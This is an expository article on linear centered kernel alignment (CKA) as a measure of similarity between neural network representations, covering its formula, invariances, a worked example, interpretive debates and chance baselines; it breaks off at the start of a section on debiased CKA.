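# Linear centered kernel alignment: what it shows when inputs change and when two models are compared

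## What linear CKA computes

Linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, gives a single score from 0 to 1 for how alike two sets of neural network activations are over the same inputs. Activations are the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it processes an image, a sentence or a heart recording. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought the measure into the study of neural networks, and it is now one of the most common ways to compare networks.

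Researchers agree on how to compute linear CKA but disagree about what a score shows. Some take a high score as evidence that two networks have learned the same structure. Others hold that a score means little until someone compares it with the score that unrelated data would give. Still others doubt that the kind of geometry CKA measures can reveal what a model encodes. Most of the dispute is about what information the score uses and what it discards.

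### Representations as matrices

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers. Each number is the output of a single unit, or "neuron", and is called a feature here. Stacking one layer's lists for n inputs gives a matrix with n rows and one column per feature. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. Linear CKA compares two such matrices, X and Y, which researchers obtain in two ways.

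Linear CKA can compare a single network's responses to two versions of every input. Duan (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, did this with six pretrained models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models' released code takes recordings with different numbers of channels, sampling rates and durations. Duan ran the same recordings through each model in the format its code takes (the native input) and in three versions converted towards a format shared by all six (the harmonised inputs): one with common channels, one with common timing and one with both. Duan then used linear CKA to compare each model's final-layer features for each harmonised version with those for the native one. Each comparison involves two matrices, with a row for each of the 3,325 test recordings and a column for each of the 768 features. The network's weights stay fixed, so any difference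 between the matrices comes from the change of input.

The other way is to give two networks the same inputs. For example, Kornblith and colleagues trained several copies of one architecture from different random starting weights and compared their layers on the same images. The networks may have different numbers of features (columns), and even when the numbers match, the fifth feature of one has no particular connection to the fifth feature of the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that shuffling the neurons of a layer changes nothing of interest, yet subtracting the shuffled matrix from the original would show a large difference. A useful measure therefore has to compare the two matrices without matching their columns.

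### The formula and the cosine

The calculation begins with centring, which subtracts from each feature its mean over the n inputs. For centred X and Y, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F )

The superscript T transposes a matrix, and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product YᵀX has one entry for every pair of a feature from Y and a feature from X. Each entry is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two features' values. Because the features have mean zero, this entry is proportional to their covariance, so the numerator is proportional to the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of features. Divided by (n − 1)², the numerator is the linear case of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general test statistic for dependence. The denominator removes the effect of overall size, so doubling every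 activation in Y leaves CKA unchanged because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four.

This form compares features with features. A second form gives the same number by comparing inputs with inputs, which makes it clear why the columns of X and Y don't need to be matched. The Gram matrix of X, XXᵀ, is n × n, and its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the network's representations of inputs i and j. The Gram matrix of Y, YYᵀ, is the same size however many features Y has. If each Gram matrix is written as a vector of n² numbers, linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

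The sum of products is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of XXᵀYYᵀ. A trace does not change when the last factor moves to the front, so

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F

which is the numerator of the first formula. The same step applied to X alone shows that ‖XXᵀ‖_F equals ‖XᵀX‖_F, and likewise for Y, which gives the denominator. Linear CKA is therefore exactly the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, an identity that *SOTAlign* (2026), a paper on aligning vision and language models, also proves for other kernels. In practice the first form is often cheaper. For the ECG models it needs matrices of 768 by 768, where the Gram matrices would be 3,325 by 3,325.

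Linear CKA is a cosine, but it ranges from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 because its numerator is a sum of squares. It is undefined when either representation gives every input the same activations, because the denominator is then zero.

Centring is a preliminary step, but it can change the result substantially. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) defined the centred measure in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* to choose among kernels (functions that assign a similarity to any pair of inputs) by how well each one aligns with the correct labels. On the splice dataset, a kernel's centred alignment had a correlation of 0.95 with its accuracy, compared with −0.45 for an earlier, uncentred version of the measure.

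### A worked example

The table shows a representation of four inputs with two features each, three altered versions of it, and the linear CKA between each altered version and the original.

| Input | Original | Rotated and shifted | Second feature deleted | Only second feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (5, 5) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (5, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (4, 3) | 0 | 1 |
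| 4 | (0, −1) | (6, 3) | 0 | −1 |
| Linear CKA with original | 1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.243 |

In the original, each feature already has mean zero. Inputs 1 and 2 each have a dot product of 4 with themselves and −4 with each other. For inputs 3 and 4, the corresponding values are 1 and −1. Every dot product between the two pairs is 0. The squared entries of the Gram matrix add up to 4 × 16 + 4 × 1 = 68, so its norm is √68, or about 8.25.

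The second version rotates every point by 90 degrees and then adds (5, 3). Centring subtracts the (5, 3), and rotation does not change dot products, so the Gram matrix is the same and the score is 1. Without centring, the score would be 0.059.

Deleting the second feature gives inputs 3 and 4 the same value, so no later stage of a network could distinguish them. The four large entries of the Gram matrix stay the same and the four small ones become zero. The products of its entries with those of the original matrix sum to 64, and the norms are 8.25 and 8, so the score is 0.970.

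Keeping only the second feature instead merges inputs 1 and 2 and removes the large entries. The sum of products is now 4, the norms are 8.25 and 2, and the score is 0.243. Both edits remove one of the two features and make one pair of inputs indistinguishable, but removing the first feature lowers the score by about three quarters, while removing the second barely changes it.

### Row pairing

Linear CKA requires the rows of X and Y to correspond, but not the columns. Row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same input or, if rows represent tokens or positions within an input, from the same token or position. The numerator multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry, and the product for row i and column j makes sense only if i and j refer to the same things in both. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) builds this asymmetry into its statistical model,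 in which the two systems share their inputs and each has its own, independently drawn neurons.

A mistake in the pairing can look like a real difference between representations. Swapping rows 2 and 3 in an exact copy of the original four inputs leaves the same four points, but the copy's score with the original drops to 25/68, or about 0.368. Mismatched rows don't bring the score to zero, because even unrelated data generally score above zero.

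The requirement is easy to meet when each row summarises one whole recording or image, but takes more care when each row represents one position in the input and one version of the input is shorter than the other.

### Variance as a weight

The two deletions scored so differently because linear CKA gives some directions in activation space more weight than others. Equation 14 in Kornblith and colleagues' paper is a third way of writing the formula that shows these weights explicitly.

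Any centred representation separates into perpendicular directions, which can be ranked by how far the inputs spread out along them. For direction i of X, let uᵢ be the list of the n inputs' positions along it, rescaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of the squared positions before rescaling. This λᵢ is the variance along the direction multiplied by n − 1. (In the language of linear algebra, uᵢ and λᵢ are an eigenvector and eigenvalue of XXᵀ.) Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

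CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along direction i of X and their positions along direction j of Y. It is 1 if the inputs have the same order and relative spacing along both directions (or are mirrored) and 0 if the positions have no linear relation. The formula includes this term for every pair of directions, weighted by the variance along both.

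In the worked example, the two directions are the two features, with λ equal to 8 and 2. When the original is compared with itself, the first direction contributes 8 × 8 = 64 to the numerator and the second contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The first direction has four times the second's variance but sixteen times its weight. Losing the second feature therefore lowers the score by only 3%, even though that feature carries a fifth of the total variance.

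Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method for comparing two sets of measurements, uses the same squared correlations without the weights. In the example, its mean squared correlation is 1 for both deletions, because the remaining feature perfectly matches a direction of the original each time. Kornblith and colleagues describe linear CKA as similar to CCA, but with each pair of directions weighted by the variance it explains. They leave open whether other weights might suit some purposes better.

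### What changes the score and what does not

Three kinds of change to a representation leave linear CKA exactly as it was, provided that every input undergoes the same change:

- adding a constant to any feature, because centring removes it;
- rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points, because dot products do not change (reordering the neurons is a special case);
- multiplying all activations by one positive number, because the denominator cancels it.

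Linear CKA doesn't change when one representation is scaled up or down, because it is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices. Xiong and colleagues instead study the distance between those matrices, which does change if every value in one representation is doubled.

Stretching a single feature changes the score. Suppose the second feature in the example doubles, putting inputs 3 and 4 at (0, 2) and (0, −2). No information is lost, since halving the feature would restore the original, and any linear readout (a simple predictor fitted on the representation) could compensate by halving one weight. Yet the score with the original is 0.857, lower than the 0.970 that followed from deleting the feature. If the second feature grows tenfold instead, the score drops to 0.281. Linear CKA is therefore not invariant in general to invertible linear maps, which can mix and stretch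 features in ways that another linear map can undo.

Copying a feature has the same effect as stretching it. Replacing the second feature with four copies of itself changes the Gram matrix in the same way as doubling its values, so the score is again 0.857. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated features, redundant features and unequal scaling among the things that change linear CKA, and proves that duplication alone can drive the score towards zero.

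Preprocessing therefore affects linear CKA. Many analyses routinely rescale every feature to unit variance, which stretches each feature by a different factor. If the features of the four inputs had been rescaled this way first, the two directions would have had equal weight, and deleting either feature would have given 0.707. Two papers can report different linear CKA values for the same networks and inputs just because they preprocessed the features differently.

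Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances because of how training by gradient descent treats activations. They wanted to compare different networks, whose columns do not correspond. The columns do correspond when one network receives two versions of its inputs, but linear CKA does not use this correspondence. If a change of input format rotated all of a layer's activations, the score would still be 1, even though every later layer would receive different numbers from the ones it had learned to process. Detecting that kind of change would require comparing the activations directly, feature by feature.

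### The score as agreement between readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) derives the same quantity from linear prediction. The target z is a list of n numbers, one for each input, and the predictions from a representation X are Xw, where w is a set of weights. The weights that make Xw line up with z as well as possible, subject to a penalty on their squared size, are proportional to Xᵀz. The predictions are therefore proportional to XXᵀz, the Gram matrix multiplied by the target. Doing the same for Y gives predictions proportional to YYᵀz.

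The agreement between the two readouts is the dot product of their predictions. Harvey and colleagues average this over many random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The average is proportional to tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the numerator of linear CKA. Normalising it in the usual way gives linear CKA.

The result relates the score to something a network's later layers might do with a representation, but two of its conditions limit how far it applies. First, the penalty favors readouts along directions of large variance over those along directions of small variance, so variance weighting appears here too. Second, the average is over targets with no structure, while in practice only a few particular targets matter, such as a diagnosis or the next word. The score can be high even when the readouts for one of those targets disagree. In the example, the version without the second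 feature scores 0.970, but no readout from it can separate input 3 from input 4.

### Earlier names and kernel versions

Statisticians knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient long before researchers applied it to neural networks. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, describe it as a measure of similarity between two configurations of points, each from a different set of measurements on the same individuals. They credit it to Escoufier's papers from 1970 and 1973. Researchers have since used it in ecology, neuroscience and food science. In food science, for instance, it might be used to compare tasters' descriptions of a set of wines with chemical measurements of the same wines. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, review this history and remark on how often separate fields have rediscovered each other's coefficients.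 They also note that when each set of measurements has a single variable, the RV coefficient equals r², the square of the ordinary correlation.

Neuroscientists use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares tables of distances between responses instead of tables of dot products. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances is identical to linear CKA when the two distance tables are centred and compared using cosine similarity.

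The "kernel" in the name is the similarity function used to build the Gram matrix. Linear CKA uses the dot product, but any suitable similarity function can replace it without changing the rest of the calculation. The usual alternative is the Gaussian or RBF kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a small bandwidth emphasises which inputs are close neighbours, and so picks up local structure that the linear version can miss. Alvarez proves in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that the Gaussian score converges to the linear one as the bandwidth grows. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear version by default.

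### Reading the number

Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1, but it is not a percentage. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the angle whose cosine is the score. The same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in angle when the scores are close to 1. A fall from 1 to 0.99 is a change of about 8 degrees, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is a change of less than 1 degree.

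Subtracting the score from 1 doesn't give a proper distance either. Williams and colleagues note that measures of this type can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This happens in the four-input example. The original is 0.030 away from the version with only the first feature and 0.757 away from the version with only the second. Those two versions have a score of 0 with each other, so the direct distance between them is 1, while the detour through the original is only 0.787. The corresponding angles satisfy the inequality, since 14 and 76 degrees add up to exactly the 90 degrees between the two versions. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers often use such scores only to rank similarity, as in saying that network A is more like B than like C, which avoids some of these difficulties.

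How much two representations share at a given score depends on how their variance is spread. Removing 19 of 100 directions of equal variance from a representation gives it a score of 0.9 with the original. If the representation has only two directions, removing the one with less variance gives the same score when that direction held almost a third of the total variance. Stretching some of the features can also give a score of 0.9, even though no direction is lost. A score of 0.9 is the cosine of an angle of about 26 degrees between two centred Gram matrices, and it does not mean that the representations are 90% the same.

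## The view that similar geometry is shared structure

Researchers who read a high linear CKA score as evidence of shared structure focus on a layer's geometry, meaning which inputs it places close together and which it places far apart. They think the individual units mean little on their own, because another training run would spread the same information over them differently. If two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way, then on this view they have learned the same structure from their data. Kornblith and colleagues describe their key insight as comparing the similarities between inputs instead of the features.

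The idea predates deep learning. Williams traces RSA, the neuroscientists' version of the method, to work in psychology by Shepard and Chipman in 1970 and in philosophy by Churchland in 1986. RSA gives the same score as linear CKA if it centres its tables of squared distances and compares them by their cosine. If K is the Gram matrix, the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Centring the table removes the first two terms, since one is constant along each row and the other along each column. This leaves the centred Gram matrix times −2, and the −2 cancels in the cosine. Typical RSA studies skip the centring, which can inflate their scores. Williams gives an example with three inputs in which linear CKA is 0 and the uncentred score is about 1/3.

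The strongest version of the view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. Most uses of the view are more modest. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) compared text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole passage) from several vendors' models. They found linear CKA scores between 0.595 and 0.881, which they interpreted as "substantial shared linear structure". This kind of interpretation depends on linear CKA ignoring the right differences between networks, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that it does.

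### Why stretching should count and rotation should not

There is also a natural argument for ignoring stretching. Suppose a layer's activations X feed into a next layer with weights W. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product XW, and therefore the network's output, unchanged. Earlier work on CCA used this argument to defend measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge the argument's appeal but raise two objections.

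The first is a theorem about measures that are unaffected by invertible linear maps. It applies to two representations of the same n inputs, X and Y, each with p features, where p is at least n and both matrices have full rank (no row is a linear combination of the others). Any such measure gives X and Y the same score against any third representation. The proof constructs an invertible matrix that maps X to Y. The rows of X are n independent vectors in a p-dimensional space, so adding p − n suitable rows produces a square, invertible matrix X′. The same step produces Y′ from Y. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y, so the measure must score X and Y alike.

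A table of random numbers almost always has full rank, so on 1,000 images, a trained layer with 4,096 features would get exactly the same score as noise. Centring lowers the rank by one, but the argument still holds. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more features than the training set has images, so it may be impossible to collect enough inputs to avoid the problem.

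The theorem does not apply where inputs comfortably outnumber features, as they do in Duan's ECG audit. There, the argument for counting stretches depends on the second objection, which concerns training. A linear readout can start with all its weights at zero and learn a target by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step then multiplies the remaining error along direction i of the representation by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the step size and λᵢ measures the spread along that direction, as before.

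In the four-input example, λ is 8 for the first feature and 2 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, each step leaves 20% of the error along the first direction and 80% along the second. After five steps, 0.03% and 33% remain. Rotating the features doesn't change these figures. Doubling the second feature raises its λ to 8, and the readout then learns both directions equally fast. At every step, the readout's predictions depend on the representation only through its Gram matrix, which is what linear CKA compares.

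Real networks are not linear readouts, but Kornblith and colleagues cite similar results for networks of unlimited width. They also point to the popularity of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales features during training, as a sign that scale matters in practice. Scale is also consistent across networks. When they trained two networks with the same architecture from different random starts and plotted the images along each network's two directions of greatest variance, the plots looked alike. A measure that ignores scale would give the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their directions of greatest variance as to a pair that match only in their directions of least variance.

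This is a good argument for giving high-variance directions more weight, though it does not show that the weighting should be the one linear CKA uses. The argument is also about how networks learn, and a trained network may put large weights on a low-variance feature and depend on it heavily, even if it began to do so late in training.

### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a test. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of the first should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each measure gave the corresponding layer the highest similarity. They left out the last of each network's ten layers, which holds the class scores. A random guess among the other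 nine would be right 11% of the time.

They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders, the parts of translation models that process the source sentence. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, and the inputs were 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. They could take the activations from any of four points within a sublayer, so the table gives a range.

| Measure | Convolutional layers matched | Transformer sublayers matched |
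|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| CCA after dropping low-variance directions (SVCCA) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, medium bandwidth | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always matched layers correctly, while the versions of CCA did about as well as guessing. Dropping low-variance directions before applying CCA barely helped, and no cut-off that Kornblith and colleagues tried revealed the layer structure. CCA still weights the remaining directions equally, whether they carry half of the variance or a hundredth of it. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the normalising denominator, matched only 22.2% of layers, presumably because layers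 with large activations score highly with every layer.

Linear CKA did less well on Transformers. Every measure did far better than chance, but CCA's mean squared correlation beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The conditions that undermine CCA in convolutional networks are absent here, because all the sublayers have the same width and the tokens far outnumber the features. Linear CKA beat CCA only at the point immediately after a step that rescales each feature, where it showed that attention sublayers resemble one another more than they resemble the feed-forward sublayers between them. CCA ignores rescaling, so it gives identical results before and after that step. The 99.3% result is therefore strong evidence that linear CKA works on convolutional networks, where rival measures had failed, but weaker evidence that its weighting is right in general. *ReSi* (2024) extended this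 kind of check to 24 measures and six tests on graph, language and vision models, partly to help researchers choose a measure for each domain.

### Depth, width and training data

A second group of experiments tested whether linear CKA is useful for studying networks that are not identical. Kornblith and colleagues made a ten-layer network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but accuracy fell to 91.3% in the deepest version, which had 66 layers. In that network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, which suggested that the later layers were doing almost nothing. To check, they fitted a simple classifier to each layer and found that its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because a separate measurement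 confirmed the pattern in the CKA scores.

In comparisons of networks of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper network seemed to fit between the layers of the shallower one. Other measures showed no meaningful correspondence between architectures. As layers got wider, networks became more similar to one another, with scores approaching 1 sooner in the early layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, had similar early layers and less similar late ones. Both were much less similar to untrained networks, so training had produced the resemblance, which the shared architecture alone could not explain.

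Kornblith and colleagues also looked at how much of a layer two networks share. They multiplied each direction of one network's representation by the other network's Gram matrix. If the networks share a direction, the multiplication leaves it pointing the same way and scales it by about the same factor as the first network's own Gram matrix does. This held for the directions of largest variance but not for the rest. In the last pooling layer, which has 64 features, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

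A defender of the view would say that this is how shared structure should look, with both networks learning the ten or so directions that the task requires and the rest being particular to each training run. It also means that two layers can score highly while most of their dimensions do not match. Kornblith and colleagues computed linear CKA separately on the images of each class and averaged the results. The averages were close to the scores for all images together, which suggests that the scores do not reflect only the separation of the classes. This is a little hard to reconcile with the ten shared directions. Perhaps a direction that separates dogs from other things also ranks the dogs by how typical they look, and the ranking is similar in both networks.

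### Vision transformers and ResNets

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known comparison across architectures. It compares ResNets with vision transformers. A ResNet is a convolutional network with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Its early layers combine only neighbouring parts of an image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches starting in the first layer. The two can be equally accurate, and Raghu and colleagues wanted to know whether they reach that accuracy in the same way.

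They computed CKA between every layer of one network and every layer of the other. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. So the ResNet needs many more layers to reach a representation that the transformer reaches early. The final third of the transformer was less similar to anything in the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly work on a special token used for classification. Larger models showed a similar pattern, with the first 100 layers of one ResNet most similar to the first 30 of the largest transformer.

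Raghu and colleagues suspected that the two models' early layers differed in the heatmap because the transformer's had access to distant patches, so they grouped the attention heads in its first layers by how far across the image each one attends. The heads that attend to nearby patches were the most similar to the ResNet's lower layers, and similarity fell steadily as the distance grew. Within the transformer, early and late layers were also alike. When they trained transformers without skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. They acknowledge that CKA reduces each comparison to one number and that finer methods may show more.

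*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) notes that high similarity between a transformer's layers may partly reflect skip connections, which copy activations forward, and that two layers can have a high CKA score while encoding different features. Skip connections do not link two separately trained networks, so they do not explain the match between the transformer and the ResNet.

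Later work supports the general pattern of the 2021 findings more than the exact fractions. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) repeated the heatmap with smaller training sets. One comparison closely resembled the original, but in another the transformer needed more layers than before to match the ResNet, so the correspondence depends on training data as well as architecture. Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, compared convolutional networks with transformers on 5,000 images and found that models cluster by family. Procrustes analysis, which rotates one cloud of points to fit another as closely as possible, produced the same clusters. In a further analysis, however, the two measures diverged significantly on 4 of the 21 model pairs.

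*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared layers without using CKA. For each of 10,000 images, it found the nearest neighbour in one layer and measured how near that neighbour was in another. Across four large models, early layers generally matched early layers best, middle layers matched middle layers, and late layers matched late layers. Representations changed irregularly from layer to layer in the convolutional model and smoothly in the transformers. One transformer, trained to predict the next pixel, was an exception because all its layers were alike and closest to the early layers of other models. Since this measure is so different from CKA, their agreement on the order of layers suggests that the order is a property of the networks and not a product of the CKA formula.

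*Norm or Direction?* (2026) applies the 2021 design to two newer vision models, VMamba and MambaOut, and finds high scores in the early stages and low ones in the last. The paper then examines the last stage with other methods, much as Raghu and colleagues followed their heatmap with interventions.

### Agreement between readouts

These experiments don't show why the geometry should matter to anything that uses the representation. Harvey and colleagues offer a reason by interpreting the score as agreement between readouts. Their derivation covers a family of measures, and linear CKA's place in that family shows what this interpretation requires.

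Each readout has weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw, with G = aC + bI

where z is the target, C is the covariance matrix of the features and I is the identity matrix. The number a sets a penalty on the size of the readout's output, and b sets a penalty on the size of its weights. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 leads to CCA. Setting a to 0 leads to linear CKA, so linear CKA describes readouts for which only large weights are costly.

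Researchers rarely fit a readout this way. They usually use ridge regression, which has a = 1 and a small positive b. As b grows, the covariance term matters less, and the predictions approach those that underlie linear CKA, apart from a constant factor. Kornblith and colleagues reach linear CKA by a similar limit in their appendix, starting from a regularised form of CCA. Linear CKA therefore describes agreement between very heavily regularised readouts. Lightly regularised readouts can use low-variance directions freely, and agreement between them is closer to what CCA measures.

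The other assumption, that the targets have no structure, is also unrealistic, because similar recordings tend to have the same diagnosis. Harvey and colleagues sketch a more general version in which the targets vary smoothly with the input. This version places a third matrix, which describes how the targets covary, between the two Gram matrices in the trace. The result is no longer linear CKA, and they leave its study to future work.

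They also show how to find the targets on which two readouts agree most and least. For the original four inputs and the version without the second feature, the agreement is 64 on the best target and 0 on the worst. Anyone interested in a particular task can compute the agreement for it directly.

*Contravariance Theory* shows that a high linear CKA implies a close fit under rotation and scaling and a high similarity under ridge regression. However, the bounds that Harvey and colleagues derive show that when the difference between two Gram matrices is spread over many dimensions, the readouts can agree well on average while the best rotation still leaves a large misfit. A low score is less informative, since networks that compute the same function can score close to zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a different approach and reaches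 the compatible conclusion that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity.

Careful users of linear CKA now describe its scope this way. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. By linear CKA, the global geometry was largely intact, but the lists of nearest neighbours had changed. Embedding models built from each pair differed by at most 0.19 points on a multilingual benchmark, so here the global geometry was the better guide to performance. They still warn against using linear CKA as a proxy for task equivalence. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), which criticises similarity analysis in neuroscience, also accepts that these measures were not designed to show that two systems have the same mechanism.

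### What the view predicts

For a network that receives native and harmonised inputs, the view predicts that a score near 1 means the network still groups the recordings as it did before conversion. Readouts fitted separately to the two versions should then give similar predictions for most targets. A large drop in the score should mean that the conversion changed what the network responds to, and readouts should usually get worse. A crop that keeps the informative part of a recording should also score highly, and the score should fall as more of that part is lost. Crop length by itself should make little difference, as long as the rows are still correctly paired.

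Defenders would say that a few high-variance directions should determine the score, because networks learn those directions first and share them across training runs. If so, removing low-variance directions should do little damage to what a representation can support. This prediction would fail if an important diagnosis depended on a low-variance direction. Two models with a high score should also support similar readouts, though models with a low score might too.

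These predictions depend on the size of the score, but the layer-matching test checks only which of nine layers scores highest. The 99.3% result would be the same if every score were squared, or changed in any other way that preserved their order. A correct match could score 0.95 against 0.60 for the runner-up, or 0.31 against 0.30. The test therefore supports the claim that one layer is more similar than another, which is mostly enough for interpreting the heatmaps of transformers and ResNets. It can't show whether a score of 0.8 between native and harmonised features reflects a small change or a large one.

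## The view that a score means little without a chance baseline

Two unrelated representations can have a high linear CKA score. For example, two tables of independent random numbers, each with 100 inputs and 768 features, score about 0.88. Some researchers therefore treat a score as evidence of similarity only to the extent that it exceeds a chance baseline, the score that unrelated representations of the same size would get.

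### Why unrelated representations score above zero

The numerator of linear CKA adds up squared covariances. Two unrelated features almost never have a covariance of exactly zero in a finite sample, and squaring stops positive and negative chance covariances from cancelling. With 768 features on each side, there are 589,824 pairs, and each adds a little to the sum.

Each diagonal entry of the two Gram matrices is the dot product of an input's representation with itself, so it is positive. When features far outnumber inputs, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are comparatively small. Both matrices are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, and their cosine approaches 1.

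To estimate the size of the effect, suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n. There are d² entries, so the expected numerator is d²n.

The denominator needs the squared norm of XᵀX. Its d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries also have an expected square of n. Each of its d diagonal entries is a sum of n squared normal variables, with an expected square of n² + 2n. The total is d(d − 1)n + d(n² + 2n) = dn(n + d + 1). Y gives the same total, so the product of the two norms is about dn(n + d + 1), and

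baseline ≈ d²n / ( dn(n + d + 1) ) = d / (n + d + 1)

This treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages and ignores centring, which replaces n with n − 1. Neither makes much difference at these sizes. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a version for unequal widths, which statisticians had already worked out for the RV coefficient.

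For 768 features, the baseline is 0.88 with 100 inputs, 0.43 with 1,000 and 0.19 with the 3,325 recordings in Duan's ECG audit. For 200 inputs and 8,192 features, the formula gives 0.976, and Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the same value on random data of that size in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. They chose those numbers because one published method for detecting whether a language model derives from another uses CKA to compare the two models' activations on 200 prompts.

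The inflation also affects representations that are related. Suppose each feature of X has a correlation of 0.5 with the matching feature of Y and none with the others. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be 0.25. With 768 features, the same approximation as before gives about 0.91 for 100 inputs and about 0.39 for 3,325 inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for any fixed number of inputs, the score in this setting approaches 1 as the number of features grows, however weak the true relationship.

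### Real activations have fewer effective dimensions

The formula assumes that the inputs spread out equally in all d directions. Real features are usually correlated, and a few directions hold much of the variance. The participation ratio measures how many directions a representation effectively uses:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. In the four-input example, the λ values are 8 and 2, so the participation ratio is 100/68, or about 1.47.

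Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use this quantity to give the exact baseline for any pair of representations. If every ordering of Y's rows is equally likely, the average linear CKA is

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

For the four-input representation and a randomly reordered copy of itself, this is 1.47/3, or 0.49.

The baseline can differ greatly from the value the Gaussian formula gives. The largest Pythia language model that Shi and colleagues tested has 4,096 features, but no layer had a participation ratio above about 167 on their 1,024 inputs. Two representations with that ratio have a baseline of 0.16, compared with 0.80 for equally spread features. If the ECG features had an effective dimension of 50, their baseline over 3,325 recordings would be only 0.015. The figure of 0.19 is therefore probably too high for the audit, but checking this requires computing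 the baseline from the activations.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal of the Gram matrix causes the inflation, one remedy is to leave it out. Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC, the unnormalised numerator, that does this. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices before centring, with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of n ones. Then

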